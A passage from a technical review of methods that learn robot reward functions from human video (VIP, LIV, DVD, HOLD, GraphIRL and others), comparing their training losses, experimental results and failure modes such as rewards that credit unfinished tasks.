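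A more substantial problem, reported in *TimeRewarder*, is that the loss is unbounded and hard to optimise reliably. Suppose that all the distances in a single clip of n steps have exactly the intended pattern but are multiplied by a factor c. The first term is then c(1 − γⁿ) and the second is 1 − c, so the loss is 1 − cγⁿ, which keeps falling as c grows. Training can therefore stretch the embedding indefinitely without improving the order or relative spacing of the frames. Ma and colleagues penalise large network weights, which may limit the stretching in practice.

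### What the encoder compares

Ma and colleagues interpret their loss as a form of contrastive learning, in which an encoder pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. Time-contrastive methods usually pull together frames that are close in time. VIP instead pulls together the first frame of a clip and the goal, which are the two frames farthest apart in time. It pushes the intermediate frames away from the goal only indirectly, by requiring each frame to be about one step farther from the goal than the next one.

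To compare the two approaches, Ma and colleagues trained small two-dimensional encoders on 100 simulated demonstrations of opening a sliding cabinet. On a held-out demonstration, the distance to the goal fell smoothly with VIP but rose and fell repeatedly with a single-camera time-contrastive loss. They also prove that the distance falls at every step of an optimal path if the embedding distance equals the true value function, up to its sign. Training on human video may come close to meeting this assumption, but the proof does not establish how well the distance works for a robot outside the training data.

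Unlike TCC, which needs several videos of the same action, VIP can learn from a collection in which no two clips show the same task, because each clip supplies its own goal. During training, Ma and colleagues cut random sections from clips and treated the last frame of each section as the goal, even if it fell in the middle of an action. For each section, they also added three pairs of frames from other videos to the second term of the loss.

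This makes far more footage usable, but it also removes the only part of XIRL's training that aligns the embeddings of different bodies. VIP has no loss term that requires a human hand beside an open cupboard to have the same embedding as a robot gripper beside one. If the encoder embeds the two similarly, it learned to do so from the variety in the human footage.

### Reward as a drop in distance

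Once the encoder is fixed, the reward for moving from one camera image to the next is the drop in distance to the goal:

R = d(o) − d(o′)

Suppose four consecutive images are at distances 5, 4, 4.2 and 1 from the goal image. The three rewards are +1, −0.2 and +3.2. They sum to 4, the first distance minus the last, so a detour that ends in the same place does not change the total reward when there is no discounting.

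Ma and colleagues rewrite this reward as −(1 − γ)d(o′) plus a potential-based shaping term whose potential is the negative distance. The best policy is therefore the same as for a reward based on the raw distance, although training with the two rewards can give different results.

The distance is also symmetric, so the encoder has to assign the same distance from A to B as from B to A. This is reasonable for opening a cupboard door but not for breaking an egg. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but report seeing no practical effect in their experiments. They also note that a still image cannot specify a task that depends on intermediate steps.

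### The simulated kitchen

The training footage came from Ego4D, a large collection of videos recorded with head-mounted cameras. Ma and colleagues used about 72,000 short clips totaling 4.3 million frames. They mainly compared their encoder with R3M, which Nair and colleagues had trained on the same clips in 2022. R3M combines time-contrastive learning with written descriptions of the videos. Both encoders also use a ResNet-50, so neither had the advantage of a larger network or different video.

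The test environment, FrankaKitchen, simulates a seven-jointed robot arm in a kitchen. The 108 runs covered 12 tasks, such as opening a microwave, and three camera positions, with three random seeds for each combination. In the easy version, the gripper started near the relevant object. In the hard version, it started above the stove for every task.

In the first experiment, a planner used the reward directly. At each step it proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions, tried them in the simulator, and used the results to choose what to do. Because the rewards add up to a difference between two distances, the score of a sequence depended only on its last image. VIP solved roughly 30% of the tasks, and it was the only encoder to make noticeable progress on the hard version.

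Ma and colleagues then let the planner try more sequences. VIP's success rate rose from 30% to 44%, while the rates for R3M and an ordinary image classifier often fell. More search helps only if high-scoring sequences also advance the task, so the rise is better evidence for the VIP reward than the initial rate.

In the second experiment, an online RL algorithm learned policies from VIP's embeddings and rewards over 500,000 practice steps in the easy version or a million in the hard one. The policies had an overall success rate of 40%, well above those trained with the other encoders. This figure is a running maximum over repeated evaluations, so it may be higher than the final policies' success rate. Policies trained with VIP embeddings but only a true reward for finishing the task solved no tasks. Exact state information did not help either. As in the XIRL experiments, much of the benefit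 came from having a signal at every step.

The researchers also trained two other common types of encoder on Ego4D, and both did poorly as rewards, so the footage alone was not enough to produce a good reward. They then tested a simpler value-learning method that kept VIP's comparison of neighbouring frames but dropped the term that pulls the first frame towards the goal. It did better than all the earlier encoders in the easy version but much worse than VIP in the hard one, where the gripper had farther to go.

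Good visual features don't necessarily give a good reward. When Ma and colleagues used the encoders only to provide input to policies that copied demonstrations, the policies succeeded 55.9% of the time with R3M and 53.6% with VIP. The large gap between the two encoders appeared only when the distances were used as rewards.

VIP's distances were not smooth everywhere. In recordings of a real robot, most of them successful demonstrations, VIP gave a negative reward at 24% of the steps. The figure was 32% for R3M and 44% for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

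### Real robots, but no trial and error

Ma and colleagues also tested VIP on four tasks with a real Franka arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks. For the fourth, closing a drawer, they used 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts. The policy learned entirely from these recordings.

The learning method, reward-weighted regression, copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that earned a high reward. Comparing it with ordinary copying, which weights all actions equally, shows what the reward contributes. The figures are success rates in percent over ten attempts:

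| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, equal weights | R3M, weighted | R3M, equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push a bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Put a toy watermelon on a plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting by VIP's reward raised average success across the four tasks from 32.5% to 85%. Each method had ten attempts per task, so small differences mean little, but the gains on the last two tasks are large. The human footage also mattered. When the researchers trained VIP from scratch on only the robot recordings for each task, its policies failed every time.

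This is a narrower result than training a new body by trial and error. The recordings already contained the arm's own actions, most of them from successful demonstrations, and the reward was only needed to identify the important ones. The policy also could not search for images that the encoder scored too highly, as an online learner or a planner can.

### Whose body the goal image shows

In the simulated kitchen, the goal image was the last frame of a demonstration by the same arm, filmed by the same camera. For the real tasks, Ma and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the last frames from all the robot demonstrations. They had trained the encoder on videos of people, but at this stage it compared images of the robot's scene with each other.

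Using a goal image of the robot itself avoids part of the transfer problem, whereas XIRL takes its goal from images of other bodies. If the robot finishes in the pose shown in its goal image, both the objects and the arm can match. The encoder still has to work on robot images unlike anything in its training data, but it does not have to match images of a hand and a gripper that have achieved the same thing.

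The distance to a goal image depends on the whole image, so moving the arm towards its final pose may earn reward even when the object stays still. Ma and colleagues found that VIP generally reduced errors in both arm and object position, which suggests that it did not track the arm alone. They acknowledge that they tested only goals from the robot's own domain, though the robot need not appear in the image. They did not test whether a photograph of a person's finished work would serve equally well.

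How much work a goal image takes depends on how the user gets it. Someone could arrange the objects by hand and photograph them, but in these experiments the image came from successful robot demonstrations, which a reward learned from human video should make unnecessary. The simulated tasks used one demonstration, and the real tasks used ten or more.

A single goal image can also be too specific, because many arrangements may count as success. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes comparing the robot's current state with several successful reference states, using the features of a policy already trained to control robots. The score is exp(−d/τ), where d is the average squared distance to the nearest few references and τ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The robot would receive the score as a reward only at the end of an attempt. The reward could be the lowest score over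 a short period, so that a momentary resemblance does not count as success. Even a score near 1 is not a calibrated probability of success.

### Replacing the picture with a sentence

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended VIP so that a written instruction could replace the photograph of the goal. It trained a text encoder together with the image encoder, so that a sentence and an image of its result have similar embeddings. Training started from CLIP and used EPIC-KITCHENS, which contains about 90,000 video segments of people in kitchens, each with a short description.

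The LIV loss adds VIP's image loss to the contrastive loss that CLIP uses. If a video consists of one repeated frame that matches its description, d(o) and d(o′) are equal, and VIP's loss with a text goal becomes CLIP's loss plus a constant. This equivalence holds only with the signs in VIP's pseudocode, which is another reason to think the printed VIP formula is wrong. LIV also replaces the distance with a scaled cosine similarity, which has a fixed range, so training can no longer reduce the loss by stretching the embedding without limit.

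LIV tracked progress in some robot videos even though it had been trained only on videos of people. In one clip, a robot lifted a hat higher than necessary before putting it on a bottle, and the estimated distance to the goal rose during the detour. In other clips, the distance to a written goal did not track progress on the task at all. The LIV paper suggests that changes in viewpoint, body and wording may be among the causes.

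A more demanding test used the reward to plan actions from a written goal. In the simulated kitchen, Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with random instructions. A reward that responds to the instruction should do much worse when the instruction is wrong. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Model | Correct instruction | Random instruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| LIV, human video only | 1.3 | 1.0 |
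| LIV, also trained on the robot's data | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| R3M, human video only | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| R3M, also trained on the robot's data | 16.1 | 0.0 |

Before the additional training, R3M did better than LIV, but it did no worse with random instructions. Its scorer had learned to give higher scores to frames farther apart in time, which usually look more different, so it rewarded any visible change in the kitchen. LIV's 1.3% is not convincing evidence that it used the instructions either. The correct instruction made a clear difference only after the additional training, which used 50 demonstrations of each task by the simulated arm.

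LIV did better on Meta-World, where it reached 29.7% with human video only, against 18.2% for CLIP and 18.3% for R3M. Training further on a million recorded steps from the environment raised LIV to 55.2%. When the planner searched more, the version trained only on human video rose to 34%, while CLIP fell to 14.7%. LIV's reward therefore partly carried over from people to a robot arm, but the strongest results in both environments came after it had trained on data from that arm.

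### Value functions as a starting point

*Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training* (Bhateja, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also learns a value function from Ego4D but does not use it as a reward. Its method, V-PTR, initializes an image encoder with weights from the value function, then continues training the encoder on robot data.

The value function V(s, g, z) takes three images: the current frame s, a possible outcome g and the person's intended goal z. It estimates the discounted likelihood of reaching g when someone in s is trying to reach z. For example, if someone is carrying a cup to the sink (z), g could be passing the stove on the way. Training uses temporal-difference learning, which makes each frame's value match the discounted value of the next frame, plus a reward if the current frame is g.

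Next, Bhateja and colleagues used offline RL to train the network on about 150,000 steps of recorded robot behaviour, with actions and rewards. Finally, they adapted it to each new task with ten demonstrations. The recordings and the tests used the same type of robot, a WidowX arm, so the human video didn't have to make up for a lack of experience with the robot's body.

They tested the policies with objects in new positions, with unfamiliar distracting objects and with unfamiliar objects to pick up:

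| Training method | New positions | New distractors | New objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V-PTR | 24 of 48 | 20 of 48 | 3 of 9 |
| VIP encoder with the same offline RL | 2 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 3 of 9 |
| Same offline RL without human video | 5 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 1 of 9 |
| V-PTR without the varied robot data | 7 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 3 of 9 |

V-PTR did best when it had both human video and varied robot data. Removing either one greatly reduced its success rate in the first two tests. With new objects, V-PTR was no better than VIP, and its count of 3 out of 9 does not match the 50% success rate reported in the paper's text.

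Bhateja and colleagues also tried VIP's reward in weighted imitation, much as in the original real-robot experiment. The resulting policies failed in all 12 attempts to open a microwave and succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts to sweep beans into a pile. V-PTR succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts at the microwave task and 6 of 12 at the sweeping task. The policies also differed in their learning algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but the high success rates on the Franka arm did not carry over to these tasks. The background may be one reason, since the researchers found that it strongly influenced the VIP-based policies, while V-PTR's policies depended more on the gripper and the objects.

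### VIP and LIV in later work

*TimeRewarder* (2026) reports less favourable results for VIP than the original experiments did. It compared methods on ten simulated Meta-World tasks, with 100 successful robot videos per task. TimeRewarder did better than every competing method, including VIP, on nine of the ten tasks, both in success rate and in the amount of practice needed. The policies received a signal for finishing the task in addition to the learned reward, so VIP did not have to detect success by itself.

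The result is stronger evidence against VIP's training loss than against its use of human footage. The main videos showed the same simulated robot that later practised the tasks, so the experiment did not test whether an encoder trained on Ego4D transfers to a new body. The experiment was also not fully independent, since Dinesh Jayaraman is an author of the VIP, LIV and TimeRewarder papers, though that gives no obvious reason to expect a bias against VIP.

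*VLD* (2025) tested VIP's loss in navigation, where a robot has to estimate how far it is from a place shown in a picture. It also tested other ways to learn distance in time, and its main experiments used a network that predicts a probability distribution over that distance.

Other researchers have used VIP and LIV to measure progress without training a robot. *SPOC* (2025) used both as baselines for tracking activities such as chopping a carrot, with the last image of each sequence as the visual goal. With VIP, the distance in the last frame is then zero because the image is compared with itself, so even an encoder with random weights would get that frame right. The intermediate frames are more informative, and a goal image from another recording would make the test harder.

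Recent methods still penalize each remaining step, often using robot data. *π∗0.6* (2025) trains a value function for a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. The value is minus the number of steps until success, scaled by the length of the longest attempt at the task, and failed attempts get a large negative value. VIP had no failures to learn from because it treated the end of every human clip as a goal reached. Like VIP, *PF-RL* (2026) defines value by the distance between the current embedding and the goal's. But it computes this distance using the features of a pretrained vision-language-action model, whereas VIP had to transfer its distances from human video to a robot absent from its training data.

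## Recognising the same task in human and robot clips

VIP learned only from the order of the frames in its clips, without action labels. Some video collections label the action in each clip, so a network can learn to recognise an action in human video and then check whether a robot is performing it. The methods in this section all use Something-Something V2, a collection of 220,847 clips of about four seconds each. Crowd workers filmed them with whatever objects they had, following 174 templates such as "Moving [something] closer to [something]".

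### An action classifier as the reward

In *Concept2Robot*, Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues (2020) used a classifier trained on human clips to score video of a simulated robot. They trained one policy per task with RL, then trained a single policy to imitate them all. The combined policy learned a large share of the 78 tasks.

*Concept2Robot 2.0*, a student project by Singh and Liao that built on the original code, describes how an attempt works. The policy receives an instruction and one image of the scene, and outputs an entire movement, which the robot carries out without correction. The classifier's confidence in the intended action becomes the reward, so the robot gets one reward per attempt rather than one per frame.

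Because this confidence is only a proxy for success, Shao and colleagues wrote a separate success test for each task. Of the four original results that Singh and Liao list, three are between 87% and 95%. The fourth, for putting one object behind another, is 43% or 51%, depending on the form of the policy.

The classifier was trained without robot clips, and its scores were sensitive to the scene. In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) later trained policies with the same reward after adding distracting objects, and success at pushing a box from left to right fell from 91% to 37%.

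### DVD: comparing two videos

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, replaced the fixed list of actions with a comparison between two videos. Their domain-agnostic video discriminator (DVD) estimates the probability that both videos show the same task. The user specifies a task with one human video, so the task does not have to be on a list.

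Each training example contains three videos:

1. **Anchor, d.** This is a robot clip half the time and a human clip otherwise.
2. **Positive, d⁺.** This shows the same task. It is a robot clip half the time if robot clips of that task exist, and a human clip if they do not.
3. **Negative, d⁻.** This shows a different task and is again a robot clip about half the time.

If R is the estimated probability, the loss for the example is

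−log R(d, d⁺) − log(1 − R(d, d⁻))

The published formula omits the minus signs, although the text describes a cross-entropy loss to be minimised. With them restored, an output of 0.9 for the matching pair and 0.2 for the non-matching pair gives a loss of 0.33, while 0.5 for both gives 1.39.

An encoder embeds each video, and a smaller network compares the two embeddings. Only the smaller network learns at this stage, because the encoder stays fixed after pretraining on all of Something-Something V2. The "unseen" test tasks were therefore missing only from the comparison network's training data, since the encoder had already trained on human clips of the same actions.

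In simulation, Chen and colleagues used 120 robot clips for each of three tasks. Only these tasks had robot clips to pair with human ones, so recognising a robot doing any other task required generalisation. The robot clips came from a planner that used the true reward, much as XIRL's demonstrations came from policies trained on that reward. Cutting the robot clips to 20 per task lowered success only slightly.

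DVD does not train a policy. It chooses actions through a planning loop:

1. The robot first moves at random, and a video-prediction model learns what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Each simulated scene required 10,000 episodes of 60 frames.
2. Starting from the current image, the planner samples 100 sequences of 20 actions, and the model predicts a video for each.
3. DVD compares every predicted video with the human demonstration.
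4. The planner picks one of the five highest-scoring sequences at random, and the robot executes it.

An attempt consists of three such rounds. The scores only have to rank the candidates usefully, but the predicted videos have to be good enough for DVD to recognise the action.

### How the number of human tasks changed success

Chen and colleagues tested DVD on three new tasks with a simulated Sawyer arm. The first three human tasks in training were the same as the robot's training tasks, and the others were unrelated to them. The figures are success rates in percent:

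| Training clips | Close drawer | Turn faucet | Push cup | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None, random actions | 20.0 | 9.0 | 32.3 | 20.4 |
| Robot only | 67.3 | 1.0 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot and 3 human tasks | 66.3 | 19.3 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 59.0 | 17.0 | 56.3 | 44.1 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 57.7 | 52.7 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 31.7 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 46.0 |

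The average peaks at nine human tasks, but the improvement from six to nine comes entirely from the faucet task, and most of the drop at twelve comes from the drawer task. With robot clips alone, the arm was good at closing the drawer but almost never turned the faucet. Chen and colleagues suspect that it went to the same part of the scene whatever the human video showed. They chose the later human tasks arbitrarily, so the average might have peaked at a different number with other tasks.

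In another experiment, DVD was trained on robot clips of the target tasks, then tested with new colours, camera positions and object layouts. Adding human clips to the training data raised success by about 20 percentage points on average, and the number of human tasks made little difference. DVD with six human tasks also beat Concept2Robot's classifier by more than 20 points. That classifier often led the robot to push the cup away even when that was not the task.

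DVD's advantage over the classifier is less clear on new tasks. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with four target tasks, in which the classifier achieved 34%, while DVD achieved 28% with three human tasks, 32% with six and 40% with nine. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on labelled human clips of the target actions.

For the real-robot experiment, Chen and colleagues trained DVD on 80 scripted clips of a WidowX200 arm for each of two tasks, plus human clips. The training scene contained a file cabinet, which they replaced with a toy kitchen for the test. The robot had to close the kitchen door, an action for which it had training clips, and push a tissue box to the left, which was new. Each cell gives successes out of 20:

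| Training clips | Close door | Push box left |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, random actions | 5 | 5 |
| Robot only | 5 | 6 |
| Robot and 2 human tasks | 7 | 7 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 13 | 14 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 9 | 11 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 10 | 9 |

Success here peaks at six human tasks. The differences between six, nine and twelve could easily be chance with so few attempts, but adding clips of six human tasks to the robot clips gives a large gain on both tasks. Concept2Robot's classifier closed the door in 4 of 20 attempts, no better than random actions.

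These results go further than XIRL's in one respect, because a physical robot used the score to choose its actions. But the same robot had appeared in DVD's training clips, so the human videos helped with new scenes and tasks rather than with a new body. The robot also spent about 75 hours moving on its own to collect data for video prediction.

### Why the score can be high before the task is done

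DVD's labels give the action in a clip, not whether the person or robot finished it. For a given pair of videos, the output that minimises the loss is

R = p_same / (p_same + p_different)

where p_same is how often such a pair occurs among the same-task examples and p_different is how often it occurs among the others. Suppose a robot pushes a drawer halfway shut. If that video, paired with a human closing a drawer, is nine times as likely to occur as a same-task example, the best output is 0.9. The drawer is still half open, but the motion is much more like closing a drawer than like opening one or pushing a cup.

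The training procedure makes such examples common. Chen and colleagues cut a random run of 20 to 40 frames from each video and keep the video's label. Clips in Something-Something V2 average about 45 frames, so a 20-frame cut covers less than half of a typical clip and may stop well before the action ends.

Giving credit for an unfinished action is useful in the first planning round, when 20 steps may not be enough to complete the task. In the last round, though, the planner may select a movement that looks typical of closing a drawer over a less typical one that actually closes it. The score also doesn't reliably indicate when the robot should stop.

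The simulated tests were too lenient to reveal much of this. A drawer that started 0.07 units open counted as closed once the opening was below 0.05, about 70% of its starting width. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse tasks.

Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of failed attempts in human video collections. A model may distinguish closing a drawer from opening one but fail to notice that a drawer has stayed partly open or slid open again. They therefore added failed robot attempts to the training data. Their method groups the failures of each task into three clusters and learns a text prompt for each cluster. Training then pushes successful videos away from these failure prompts and towards the ordinary description of the task.

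On new tasks, their reward reached 69% with six human tasks and 67% with nine, well above DVD, but much of that gap could come from their larger pretrained video-language model. Comparisons within their own method are better evidence. Adding failed clips raised success, and the failure prompts worked better than a plain success-or-failure loss, which gave high rewards to some failed attempts at new tasks.

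The choice of failures matters too. Yang and colleagues got better results from a mixture of random movements and near-successes than from either alone. Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot that had to push an object onto a marker. It learned instead to move its arm in an odd way that left the task unsolved, but the classifier gave this a success probability of 1.0 because its training data had not included that kind of failure.

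### Estimating the time left, without action labels

Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, asked how far an image is from a goal image instead of which action a clip shows. This at least gives a half-closed drawer and a closed one different target scores. Their method, HOLD, uses Something-Something V2 without its action labels and needs no robot clips to train the score. It has two variants:

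- **Regression, HOLD-R.** The network receives a frame s_t and a later frame s_{t+δ} from the same clip, and learns to predict δ, the number of frames between them. The loss is (d(s_t, s_{t+δ}) − δ)². The version used in the main experiments also sees a few recent frames, and it started from a network that had trained on the action labels, although the method does not require this.
- **Contrastive, HOLD-C.** An encoder trains with the single-camera time-contrastive loss, but on many tasks at once. Frames less than 0.2 seconds apart count as close in time, and those more than 0.4 seconds apart as distant. The distance to the goal is the ordinary distance between embeddings.

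The regression variant can learn that going from A to B takes less time than going back, which suits tasks such as dropping an object. The contrastive variant, like VIP, must assign the same distance to both directions.

Alakuijala and colleagues argue that a robot need not work at human speed, because ranking states by their distance from the goal can give the same order even if one body is twice as slow. This holds less well when strategies differ. In the sweeping task, for example, one of two block arrangements may be nearer to completion for the long stick and the other for the gripper.

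For a new image s′ and goal image g, the reward is

r = −max(0, d(s′, g) − d(g, g)) / T

Some clips continue after the person has finished, which can teach the regression model that two identical images of a finished task are some time apart. The term d(g, g) corrects for this. The scale T makes the penalty about 1/3 at the start of an attempt. In most experiments the robot also received a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

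The distance penalty is not a change in potential, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that the best policy under the sparse reward stays the best once the penalty is added. Alakuijala and colleagues also tried rewarding the drop in distance from one step to the next, as VIP does, but it worked worse.

They tested HOLD on five tasks with simulated arms. Unlike the XIRL policies, these learned from camera images:

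| Task | Distance and sparse reward together | Distance reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Push a puck | 10 times fewer steps than sparse reward alone | Arm matched its goal pose but ignored the puck |
| Open a drawer, with an intermediate goal image | At least 18 times fewer steps | HOLD-R about equal to sparse reward alone |
| Close a drawer | Faster | Solved in 22,000 steps |
| Turn a faucet | Faster | No success reported |
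| Push a cup | Slightly faster | No success reported |

For the puck, HOLD-C with the sparse reward needed 80,000 steps to reach a level that took 800,000 with the sparse reward alone. For opening the drawer, it needed 150,000 steps, compared with more than 2.75 million. But the drawer result depended on an extra image that divided the task into reaching the handle and pulling it. With just a final goal image, the robot only matched the position of the arm.

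The failure with the puck has the same cause, and the sparse reward corrects it because it is given only when the puck arrives. Some of the speed-up comes from just having a goal image. Even the pixel difference from that image, combined with the sparse reward, helped the robot learn to push the puck in fewer steps, though it still needed many more than with HOLD.

The tasks did not have to appear in the human clips. Something-Something V2 has no clip of someone turning a faucet to the right, and probably none of someone pushing a puck-like object towards the camera. The closest matches to the puck task were three clips labelled as moving a cap towards the camera. In one, someone pulls a baseball cap along a surface, and in the other two, people lift a bottle cap to the lens.

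Alakuijala and colleagues could not use held-out human clips to choose the network that would give the robot the best reward. They measured how well each network's distances ordered the frames of a clip, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect order. The network with the better robot results scored lower than an alternative for both HOLD-R (0.67 against 0.71) and HOLD-C (0.62 against 0.66).

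### What each method needs

The methods move the work to different places. The table covers what is needed to train the score and specify a task, not the robot's practice or the data for video prediction:

| Method | Action labels for human clips | Robot clips | Task specification at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept2Robot | Yes | None | One of the classifier's 174 actions |
| DVD | Yes | 120 for each of 3 tasks in simulation, 80 for each of 2 on the real robot | One human video |
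| Adapt2Reward | Yes | 560 per training task in the main experiments, including failures | A written instruction |
| HOLD | Not required | None | A goal image from the robot's camera, sometimes two |

HOLD needs the least training data, but someone has to set up the robot's scene in its finished state and photograph it, and most of the tasks still needed a way to detect success. DVD uses a human video instead of that photograph, which may be easier to provide, but it also needs robot clips, and its planner has to learn to predict video in each new scene. HOLD doesn't need to learn video prediction, and it solved the easier tasks in 200 to 300 practice episodes when it also had the sparse reward.

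The demonstration can also specify a task without a reward. *Learning Video-Conditioned Policies for Unseen Manipulation Tasks* (2023) used annotated clips from the same collection to map a human video directly to robot behaviour. Zhang and colleagues find that most reward models now take a sentence as the goal, as does Video-Language Critic, a later model from Alakuijala. A sentence is easier to supply than a video or goal image, but it leaves out physical details that either could show.

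## Scoring objects and their motion instead of the body

HOLD scored the whole image, including the robot arm, so the arm matched its goal pose and ignored the puck. A scorer can avoid this by using a description of the objects instead of the image. Let z(o) be such a description of image o, for example a list of object coordinates, and let the reward depend only on z(o). Any two images with the same z(o) then have the same reward, regardless of the table's colour or the body in view, even if that body was absent from the training videos.

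The argument applies only to what z leaves out, so if z includes the hand's position, the reward can still depend on the hand. The objects' movements can also reflect the demonstrator's body, since a person may move three things at once while a gripper moves one. A separate program must also extract z from the camera image, and its mistakes become errors in the reward.

### GraphIRL: boxes instead of pixels

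Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, replaced XIRL's images with boxes around objects and kept most of the rest. Their method, GraphIRL, has five steps:

1. **Detect.** A detector trained on YouTube footage of hands and objects draws a box around each of them in every frame.
2. **Build a graph.** Each box becomes a node, described by the coordinates of two opposite corners and the distances from its centre to the other centres. Every node has a link to every other node.
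3. **Encode.** An interaction network, which processes objects in pairs, turns the graph into an embedding.
4. **Align.** The network trains with temporal cycle-consistency, as XIRL's encoder does.
5. **Score.** The reward uses XIRL's formula, based on the distance to the average final embedding.

For a box with description oᵢ, the interaction network computes

f(oᵢ) = A( S(oᵢ) + Σⱼ P(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

where A, S and P are small neural networks and the sum runs over the other boxes. S processes the box alone, while P processes it together with one other box, such as a cube and its target. The mean of f over all boxes is the embedding. The pairs matter: in simulated pushing, success fell from 0.80 to 0.61 when Kumar and colleagues substituted an ordinary network that took all the boxes as one long list.

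Boxes remove colour and texture but not the demonstrator. Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) point out in *GORDON* that the hand or robot has its own node in GraphIRL. GraphIRL needs that node to score a task such as reaching for a marker. But a long stick has a different box from a gripper, so the embedding can still depend on which body is present.

To test GraphIRL under a change of scene, Kumar and colleagues made a version of the X-MAGICAL sweeping task with blocks of random colour, shape, size and orientation. They learned a reward from three bodies in the original scene, then used it to train the fourth in the varied one. The gripper reached a success rate of 0.58 with GraphIRL and 0.35 with XIRL, and the long stick reached 0.99 and 0.56. When they learned the reward in the varied scene and trained the fourth body in the original, GraphIRL did best for three of the four bodies.

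When only the body changed, the two methods performed about equally. GraphIRL's advantage in this benchmark therefore comes from its robustness to changes in the blocks' appearance. The experiment gives little reason to think that boxes transfer better than images from one body to another.

### From human videos to a real arm

Kumar and colleagues also learned rewards from videos of people doing three tasks: reaching for a marker, pushing an object to a target and putting a peg in a box. They had between 162 and 256 videos per task, with varied objects and positions. A simulated xArm learned each task from camera images, with no reward from the environment, and the researchers then ran the policies on the physical arm. They also repeated the State Pusher task with a target that moved between attempts. The table gives success rates, with 15 trials for each real-robot figure:

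| Task | GraphIRL | XIRL | Hand-written reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach, simulation | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Push, simulation | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| State Pusher, simulation | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Reach, real robot | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Push, real robot | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Peg in box, real robot | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

GraphIRL beat XIRL on every task. On the real robot, it beat the hand-written reward only at pushing, by two trials out of 15. Its larger lead in simulated pushing may be due more to the hand-written reward than to GraphIRL. The hand-written reward measured only the distance between the object and its target, so it did not reward moving the gripper towards the object, whereas GraphIRL's graph includes the gripper and its distance to everything else.

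XIRL's poor result on State Pusher is surprising because Zakka and colleagues had used the same task to show that a reward learned from human videos could train a simulated arm. However, their target stayed in one place, and Kumar and colleagues state that XIRL, unlike GraphIRL, had used the environment's reward to improve its performance. If so, the original experiment shows that the learned reward helped an arm that also received the environment's reward, which is a weaker result than learning from the learned reward alone.

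The comparison was not quite fair to XIRL, though. During reinforcement learning, GraphIRL computed its boxes from the simulator's exact object positions, while XIRL used rendered images. Part of GraphIRL's advantage may therefore come from having exact positions. The simulated training didn't test whether GraphIRL's reward would work with a detector that had to find the robot gripper and objects hidden behind the arm. The real-robot trials didn't test this either, because the policies were already trained and no longer needed a reward.

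### How XIRL fails when the colours change

Kumar and colleagues plotted the rewards for individual attempts to find out what had gone wrong with XIRL. Successful pushes received low rewards because even their final images were far from the goal in the embedding space. In one failed attempt, XIRL's reward indicated progress even though the box got no closer to the target. The human videos and the simulated scene looked so different that embedding distance to the goal no longer measured progress on the task.

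Protopapa and colleagues measured the same failure when the body did not change. They trained rewards on 25 simulated demonstrations of a robot arm opening a box and putting two shoes inside. They then divided the average total reward of successful attempts by that of failed ones. Both averages are negative, so a ratio below 1 means that successful attempts scored higher, and a ratio above 1 means that failed attempts did. For example, averages of −50 for successes and −100 for failures give a ratio of 0.5.

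XIRL's ratio was 0.898 in the original scene, narrowly favouring success. When the researchers changed the colours of the scene and objects, it rose to 1.759. GraphIRL's ratio stayed at 0.794, but it could not have changed, because the boxes and object labels again came from the simulator. With a real camera, new colours could affect the detector.

They also tested a more realistic kind of error by moving each box by about a centimetre at random in every frame and changing its size by about 5%. GraphIRL's ratio barely changed. Their own method, GORDON, also uses a graph of objects, and its ratio depended heavily on whether the graph included a node for the robot. With that node, the noise raised the ratio from 0.760 to 0.985, almost erasing the difference between success and failure. Without it, the ratio fell from 0.629 to 0.583.

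Leaving the robot out of a scorer does not always help. Removing it from GraphIRL worsened the ratio from 0.794 to 0.877. The arm's position can help tell a good attempt from a bad one, though it can also distract from the objects. GORDON gives double weight to objects that have moved, which may partly make up for the missing information about the arm.

Protopapa and colleagues also trained policies with these rewards. On six three-dimensional tasks, GraphIRL succeeded in 3.8% of attempts at pulling an umbrella out of a stand and never succeeded at the other five. GORDON reached 92.5% on the umbrella task. But it also splits long tasks into stages and adds a bonus when a classifier recognises the end of a stage, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of its graph. With GORDON's distance reward but no bonus, the arm opened the shoe box in 86.4% of attempts but placed the first shoe in only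 2.5%. With the bonus, it placed the first shoe in 98.8%.

### Following the path of an object

GraphIRL learns a measure of progress from many videos. Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-Sim*, start from a single video and write the reward directly from how the object moved. The robot learns in a simulated copy of the scene:

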